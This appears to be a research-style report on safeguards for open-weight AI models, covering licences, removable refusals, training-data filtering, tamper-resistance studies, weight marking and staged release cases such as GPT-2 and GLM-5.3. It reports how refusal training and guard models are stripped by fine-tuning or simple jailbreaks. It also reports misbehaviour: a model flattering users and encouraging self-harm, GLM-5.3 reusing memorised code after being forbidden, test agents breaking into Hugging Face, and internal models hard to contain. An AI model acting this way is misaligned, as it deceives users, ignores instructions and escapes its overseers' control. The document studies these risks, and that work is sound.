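Automatic approval mainly gives the developer a record of who accepted the terms, which could help in a contract dispute. Case-by-case approval can keep people out, but only if the developer checks what applicants say. Even then, the developer may reject an honest student with no institution behind them or approve a dishonest applicant with a university email address.

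A gate doesn't stop an approved person from passing the files on, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. Modified versions make the problem harder. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 without a gate on 25 August 2026. By 2 September, volunteers had released several compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and one set had 74,544 downloads, according to noze. If Z.AI had gated the original, it would also have had to make everyone who published a modified version gate it too.

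A developer can also try to exclude whole countries through the licence. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that MiniMax's licence for the weights of its H3 model excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. The exclusion also covers anything the model produces. MiniMax offers H3 worldwide as a hosted service with built-in safeguards. A European company's lawyers would probably tell it to use the hosted version, but the clause does not physically stop anyone in the excluded countries from running the weights.

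### Restrictions that disappear

People often don't pass on a licence's terms, even when the licence requires it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from models on Hugging Face to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched GitHub for the names of about 9,000 popular models, checked that each program used the model it mentioned, and compared the program's licence with the model's.

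The licences conflicted in 35.5% of about 362,000 links between a model and a program. Most conflicts were between a model with a licence written specifically for AI and a program with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with such AI licences had a licence of the same kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which ignore the special terms in AI licences, the rate was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues consider that figure misleadingly low, but their own may overstate how often licence terms are broken. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code while the model keeps its original terms, and many programs may fetch the model from Hugging Face instead of including a copy. The study is better evidence that the restrictions become hard to notice. Someone who reads only the program's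 MIT licence wouldn't learn that some uses of the model are banned.

Confusion probably explains much of this. Jewitt and colleagues found that the programmers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their software.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that when a modified model had a different licence from its parent, the change was usually from restrictive terms, such as those of Llama, Google's Gemma and RAIL, to permissive or "copyleft" ones. Copyleft licences allow any use but require modified versions to stay under similar terms.

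### Llama's military use and the lack of court cases

The best-known alleged breach involves Llama, whose terms banned military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for handling military intelligence. Meta said any such use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes from this case that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about what the licence allows. The case is good evidence that a licence's ban on military use doesn't stop a foreign military, though it doesn't show how much Llama helped. Meta also changed its position on military use within days of the case being reported, opening Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

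Meta might not have won in court even against a defendant it could reach. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect most model weights, so there may be nothing to license. They also doubt that developers could rely on contract law instead. They knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, though some accounts had been suspended.

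Ordinary software licences have a stronger legal basis than licences for model weights because copyright clearly covers code that people write. In a 2008 case about model railway software, a US appeals court held that breaking an open-source licence's conditions can infringe copyright. Developers of AI models can't assume that courts will treat weights the same way.

Websites that host models can act faster than courts. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff explained a removal by citing a section of the licence of the project behind the model. Hugging Face at first hid who had requested the removal, then said after press coverage that it was the rights holder. Licence terms can therefore give a website grounds to remove politically awkward models as well as dangerous ones.

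### Why use restrictions conflict with open source

A licence that bans particular uses isn't open source by the usual definition, even if the bans are reasonable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the definition's ten criteria, including no discrimination against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". A licence that bans military use doesn't meet this criterion, and neither does one that treats large cloud companies differently from small ones.

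Defenders of the rule point out that programmers routinely combine software from many projects, which would be much harder if each project had its own list of banned purposes. RAIL licences already differ in their wording, so a company that uses several models may have to follow several versions of what looks like the same ban. Some bans are also open to interpretation. People disagree about what counts as disinformation, for example, so a cautious company may avoid legitimate work rather than risk a dispute.

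Supporters of use restrictions can reply that a general AI model has many more harmful uses than most software, and that its developer shouldn't have to permit all of them. The two sides could agree that such licences are legitimate as long as nobody calls them open source. But the name has commercial value, and it can have legal consequences because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

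A model with a permissive licence may still not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires information about training data. Mozilla examined 16 prominent open releases and found that none included the required information.

### Who follows the terms

Licences have the most influence on companies, which have lawyers and could lose money and reputation. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft and DigitalOcean that could give it a share of up to 30%. The talks suggest that large companies take Moonshot's K3 licence seriously, even though it had not yet brought in significant revenue. Futurum Group argues that device makers and software companies won't build products on a model whose licence has conditions.

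Licences burden honest users. A small company may need legal advice to find out whether it can use a model, and a researcher may give up on one because the terms are unclear. People planning fraud or a cyberattack are already willing to break the law, so they have little reason to obey a licence, and they can download the weights without using their real names.

Use restrictions are more likely to work against identifiable businesses that want to do something harmful but legal. For example, a company selling software to monitor workers might avoid a model whose licence banned that use, because a customer or competitor could expose the breach. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has no list of banned uses and only requires users to obey the law. Meta also dropped its list when it moved to Apache 2.0.

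## Safeguards that remain once weights are public

A licence only restrains people who choose to follow it, so developers have looked for technical safeguards that work without the user's cooperation. Filters and account checks run on the provider's servers and don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. Other safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy includes them, although users can weaken or remove many of them.

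| Protection | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Lost, because anyone can run a copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring for misuse | Lost, unless people use the model through a company that monitors them |
| Updates and withdrawal | Reach only the people who choose to update |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the weights, but further training can remove them |
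| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Stay until someone teaches the model the subject or puts the information in a prompt |
| Identifying marks in the weights | Stay unless later changes erase them |

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why it matters that a developer cannot update copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025 outsiders found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

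### Safeguards that users can remove

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, some developers publish a guard model, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. Anyone running the main model can leave out the guard model, and the refusal training can also be undone. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose guardrails people have deliberately removed. Hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release.

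Even so, Tse and colleagues think removable safeguards are worth including. They prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. A school that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model, for example, has good reason to leave the refusals in place. Someone acting on impulse may give up when the model refuses. Refusals are less likely to deter anyone willing to search for an altered version.

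Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning a model on harmless data made it more willing to answer harmful requests. A business that adapts a model to its own work therefore needs to check afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard for biological threats, using harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

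A language model drew up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the topic being filtered out. The strong filter then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a second AI system to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final phase, and removed only 4.96% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

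The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they did no better than chance on biological threat questions that didn't list possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of text over 10,000 steps, each a round of adjustments to the weights. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly removed the protection provided by one of those methods, but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

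O'Brien and colleagues warn that 10,000 training steps is not much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power. The collection they used, together with its accompanying tests, cost its makers over $200,000. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

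### When the prompt supplies the missing information

Filtering fails when the user gives the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and showed the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

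This failure may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. That argument is stronger for looking up a fact than for a long project in which the model has to find and combine many sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

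The same property could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train the model without the sensitive knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users.

### Knowledge, behaviour and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies such as abusive language. In two earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. A model can be abusive without any specialist knowledge, and it may need some familiarity with abuse to recognise and avoid it.

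Hacking skills may be particularly hard to filter out, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The gap is important because Z.AI tightened the licence for GLM-5.3 over the model's hacking skills, not its knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues found that adding false information about biological threats to the training data gave no clear improvement over filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about those threats. The researchers suspect that this material made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

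### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering training data by whole documents discards useful text and misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, such as biology.

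After token filtering, the researchers' largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Restoring the token-filtered model's medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring that of a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a process meant to erase that knowledge.

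Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model more likely to refuse questions on the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model might fail to refuse questions on a subject it can't recognise. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

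In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models to predict text on the unwanted subject, medicine, less well. They first removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more likely. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that made the correct next token in some of the removed documents less likely.

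Researchers measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed about three times as much as a model protected by filtering alone, and at about a billion parameters it needed 20 times as much. Performance hardly changed on general text but fell somewhat on biology.

The largest suppressed model caught up after only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and the filtered one after only 100,000. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed. Their figure for filtering is far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style long before it can answer hard questions about their content.

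In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. The same model can be written as different sets of weights that give identical answers but respond differently to further training. Switching between these versions could erase the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one, or even reverse it. The researchers conclude that the absence of dangerous information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't show what would happen over the 10,000 steps of the original study, but they do show that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of protection. The filtered model still lacks the dangerous information when someone first downloads it.

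### Training a model to resist later changes

Other researchers accept that a model has learned something dangerous and try to make its safeguards hard to undo. Some simulate attacks during safety training, so that the model learns to keep refusing after someone modifies it. Others use unlearning. Papers that introduce such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them.

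Part of the problem is that each team has chosen its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored at least 0.74 for harmfulness under the most effective attack. In early checks, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as vulnerable as smaller ones.

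The defences mostly failed or damaged the models' abilities too much. One, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack. After the researchers tuned one called Booster, it cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a weak attempt, but it would not stop someone prepared to try a stronger attack.

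Defences that slow down later training may be limited in what they can achieve. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of these defences, an attacker who knows enough can restore the normal training speed, though doing so makes the model larger. The proof doesn't rule out defences that work in some other way.

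### Evidence from leading models

The most encouraging results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers did not train it to compete with others of its size. Token filtering and suppression have been tried only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The benefit of both methods grew with model size, but nobody has shown that this trend holds for leading models or real threats.

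The main evidence from a leading model is less favourable. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss found one form of data filtering ineffective. The problem may lie in that particular method rather than in data filtering generally, since results seem to depend on the details of the filter. The model stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold after hostile fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that filtering was the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

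Developers' reports give little information about these safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. They may have done more than they reported. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a new model's training text, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for later.

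Outsiders have no easy way to check such statements. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it left out certain data without revealing the rest, but producing the proof for a model trained on trillions of tokens would take far too much computing power at present.

### Tracing modified copies

If a model turns up inside a criminal service, investigators may want to know where it came from. To help them trace it, a developer can mark the weights before release. It might train the model to give a distinctive response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern across the weights that it can later detect. Marks that depend on the text-generation software are less useful, because users can run the model with different software.

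Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can make some marks in its weights undetectable. People do these things for ordinary reasons, so a mark may disappear even if nobody meant to remove it. Researchers have no standard test of which marks survive several such changes in a row.

Comparing an unmarked model's weights with those of known models can sometimes reveal its origin. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models that combine several parent models, and on models trained on another model's answers without copying its weights.

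Tracing identifies a model but not the person using it. It can help a developer enforce a licence or help a website find copies of a model it has banned.

### What hosting platforms can do

Tse and colleagues think that controls after release can come mainly from the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them for customers. A distribution site can remove an unsafe version or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. A company that runs the model can filter requests, monitor use and close accounts, which restores much of the control the original developer gave up. These measures don't reach people who run the model on their own machines.

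Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. Some unsafe versions are advertised as "uncensored", but others look like ordinary modifications. Testing every upload for dangerous behaviour would be expensive, and testing what each could do after further training would cost even more. Better tracing could help a platform that has found one unsafe model look for models derived from it.

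Platforms also have to decide what counts as unsafe. The case for removing a model is clearest when its purpose is obviously abusive. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. A text model that answers every question is a harder case, because security teams sometimes need one, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its own systems.

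### Splitting a model between a device and a server

A developer can also release only part of a model. In split deployment, some of the model's layers (the stages through which it processes an input) run on the user's device and the rest stay on the developer's server. The user can inspect and adapt the local part but needs the server to get an answer, so the developer can still cut off access. Casper and colleagues suggest split deployment as an intermediate step before a usual open-weight release, which would let outsiders run the whole model.

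Most research on splitting models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' data private. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers from their inputs and outputs. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. Splitting also slows the model, since a language model has to exchange data with the server for every token it generates.

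Other ways of keeping some control are further from practical use. A developer could tie a model to approved hardware, but users would need specialised, secure machines. The developer could also release the weights in encrypted form, so that the model worked only on inputs the developer had encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b is thousands of times larger.

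## Releasing in stages, or not at all

Determined attackers can remove most safeguards from a model once its weights are public, so the developer needs to deal with serious dangers before releasing them. Staged release gives the developer time to do this and a chance to stop if something goes wrong. If the developer never releases the weights, the public gets only limited access to the model, or none.

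### What the time between stages is for

Between stages, the developer can test the model further, watch how the first users behave and fix faults. People outside the company can also prepare. For example, a bank that knows cheap voice imitation is coming can stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity. Solaiman notes that stages have no standard length, and that thorough research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

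How much a developer learns from a staged release depends on what it releases first. If it starts with a smaller version, it has to guess how people would use the stronger one. Hosting the full model first lets the developer watch people use that model and still withdraw it. But filters restrict what those customers can do, so their behaviour may not show what others would do with the weights.

A leak can end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

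Early testers may hold back unflattering results if they fear the developer will cut off their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, therefore suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abusive posts, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Larger versions generally wrote better, so the company released the smallest first.

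| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A report on risks and a template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report | 6.91 |

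By Commey's count, OpenAI released the largest model's weights 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, it let researchers at four institutions study the larger models privately. One of them, Cornell University, produced the credibility scores by asking people to rate the model's text. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

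The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but it had said in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. On a large website, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

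OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. Most of the people involved showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups would have been much harder to observe.

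When OpenAI released the largest model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and argued that the model was only slightly more convincing than the one it had released in August. Comparing it only with the August model made the increase look small, because that left out the much larger rise in the credibility score between the May and August models, from 6.07 to 6.72.

### Replication and criticism

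Other researchers soon built similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released its largest version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

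Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions. They also found it hard to learn how far other groups had got, because laboratories usually keep unpublished work private. OpenAI therefore had to decide when to release the model without knowing how long a delay would be useful.

Some critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its model and hindering reproducible science. By the time OpenAI released the largest version, the warning had become something of a joke, as The Next Web's headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) shows.

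The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay helped, or that OpenAI was looking in the wrong places, so it doesn't prove the critics right. The delay produced useful research on detection and persuasion, and it influenced other developers, some of whom held back their own larger models.

But OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that a better system might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models. They add that every new partner makes a leak more likely.

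OpenAI completed the staged release to give the field a full test case, even though other developers had published larger models since August. By then the delay probably did little to keep the technology from anyone.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Users could download GPT-2's weights at every stage, so OpenAI couldn't take back any version. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 at first only as a hosted service, which it could still withdraw. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

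eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai restricted sensitive functions for exploiting software flaws to vetted security partners. The public version was meant to refuse malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

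According to Z.AI's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Its hacking skills grew unexpectedly fast, though Z.AI had deliberately trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the surprise was how much better the model became at exploiting flaws.

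Z.AI's own tests show the difference:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full attack) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card calls Anthropic's model Fable 5, while eWeek calls it Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

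As noze explains, CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known bug, not whether it can discover new flaws, and success depends heavily on how much information the model receives. One older model's score rose from 3.45% to 17.12% when testers gave it more information. Z.AI reported the 84.5% score itself, and GLM-5.3 was not on the benchmark's public leaderboard when noze checked on 18 August.

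ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% means it completed a little over half of the steps on average, not that it produced complete attacks on half of the targets. The model was roughly level with the best closed models at triggering known flaws, but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks.

### What happened during the two weeks

Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, although some accounts give 25 August. The model card describes how the company ran its benchmarks but gives no results from the extra safety evaluation. It doesn't report what the security partners found or whether Z.AI changed the model in response. One visible change was the stricter licence.

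Z.AI could also have used the time to help others repair their software. At launch it published a register of flaws in open-source projects and offered to scan maintainers' code. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 of these flaws. But noze points out that outside organisations, including a security company and two university laboratories, had submitted most of the findings. The register therefore doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 could do alone.

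On 18 August the register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and 2,383 of them were still confidential. Some may already have been fixed privately. But two weeks is far less than the 45 or 90 days that software makers commonly get, which left many of them too little time to prepare.

Strengthening the model's refusals could not achieve much either, since anyone with the weights could remove them with further training. Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the public model. The limits on sensitive functions also stopped working once outsiders could run GLM-5.3 themselves. The delay's main security benefit would have been the head start it gave defenders, but the model card doesn't describe how they used it.

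### What outsiders found afterwards

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, objected before the weights came out. On 17 August he wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the leading level would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells competing models, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but neither fact makes his objection wrong.

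*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had performed poorly on the hardest part of ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's results were more worrying. In an assessment published on 17 September, US government testers at CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

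Anthropic's researchers also tested the model and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but didn't work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison, but another team also found that GLM-5.3 rarely refused.

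The security company Irregular tested the released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several steps that depended on earlier ones. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

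Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model used memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, and it repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade this. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software, since some of its success may come from recognising the program. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code as well.

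Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. This supports Z.AI's claim of a large improvement.

All of these evaluations measured what GLM-5.3 could do under test conditions, and none documents a real attack using it. This is only weakly reassuring, because nobody can monitor private copies. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the weights too, and Hugging Face had already relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach.

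The evaluations came too late to inform the decision to release the weights. CAISI published about three weeks after the release, Anthropic a month after, and Irregular and the Japanese institute about two months after. If Z.AI had waited for the first two, it would have known that outsiders could easily get past its safeguards, and it could still have chosen to offer the model only as a hosted service.

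### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI had followed a similar schedule a month earlier. It opened Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. To an outsider, this gap looks much like Z.AI's two weeks.

There is little evidence that safety was the reason for the delay. Moonshot announced the release date for the weights when it launched the model, and Wagner's remark about GLM-5.3 suggests that he knew of no public safety justification for the delay. A company has other reasons to host a model first. For 11 days, anyone who wanted Kimi K3 had to use a service that Moonshot controlled. Moonshot also had time to prepare for others to run a very large model, for which it recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

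Whatever Moonshot intended, the gap was useful for safety because UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking skills and published their results before the weights came out. GLM-5.3's delay had a declared safety purpose, but the public saw no comparable government assessment of that model until after its release.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer may decide that no public release is safe enough. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether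 to keep future leading models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before it released Fable 5. That precedent suggests the new pause could also be temporary, and shows that some people can still have access to a model during a pause on general release.

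Holding back a model keeps criminals from using it through an ordinary account, but the developer's own use can still cause harm, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Commey notes that OpenAI's investigation, published on 26 August, identified the main cause as IM1, an internal research model that no customer had access to.

A model may even be more dangerous inside a company in some respects. Developers often run internal models with fewer restrictions to study them, and may connect them to code and computers that customers could never reach. Outside researchers also have less chance to notice a problem. But staff can closely supervise a small number of uses and switch the model off, which nobody could do with millions of downloaded copies. The Hugging Face case shows that internal use needs its own safeguards, but it doesn't show that publishing IM1 would have been safer.

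Anthropic has begun to treat internal use as a separate stage. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei also said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

A company can pause releases without pausing development. If it keeps improving models it doesn't release, the public knows less and less about what the strongest ones can do. The company can also use those models to get ahead of competitors, so it may benefit from a restriction it presents as a sacrifice. Even delaying training may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three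 days.

One company also cannot keep a capability from the public indefinitely if others develop it. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight model trailed leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Fasano and colleagues say that models comparable to Mythos Preview appeared within five months of its announcement. Anthropic's filters would not affect someone who used GLM-5.3 instead.

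### What would have stopped the release

A release stage is most useful if the developer knows in advance what result would make it stop. In August 2019 OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 or a partner's findings could change its plan to release the largest version. It didn't say how serious the misuse or findings would have to be, which left it free to decide later. Its partners then showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate to rely on alone. The company still released the largest model, though clear evidence of a large disinformation campaign might have stopped it.

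Z.AI announced GLM-5.3's two-week schedule before the extra evaluation was complete. A fixed date helps users plan, but it puts pressure on the testers, who have to find a problem serious enough to justify breaking a public promise. The model card lists no result that would have made Z.AI keep the weights private. Under the framework Z.AI published with Concordia AI in November, a model that crosses a "red line" should not be released. If Z.AI said where GLM-5.3 fell in that framework, outsiders could judge whether the company would apply it to a product it wanted to sell.

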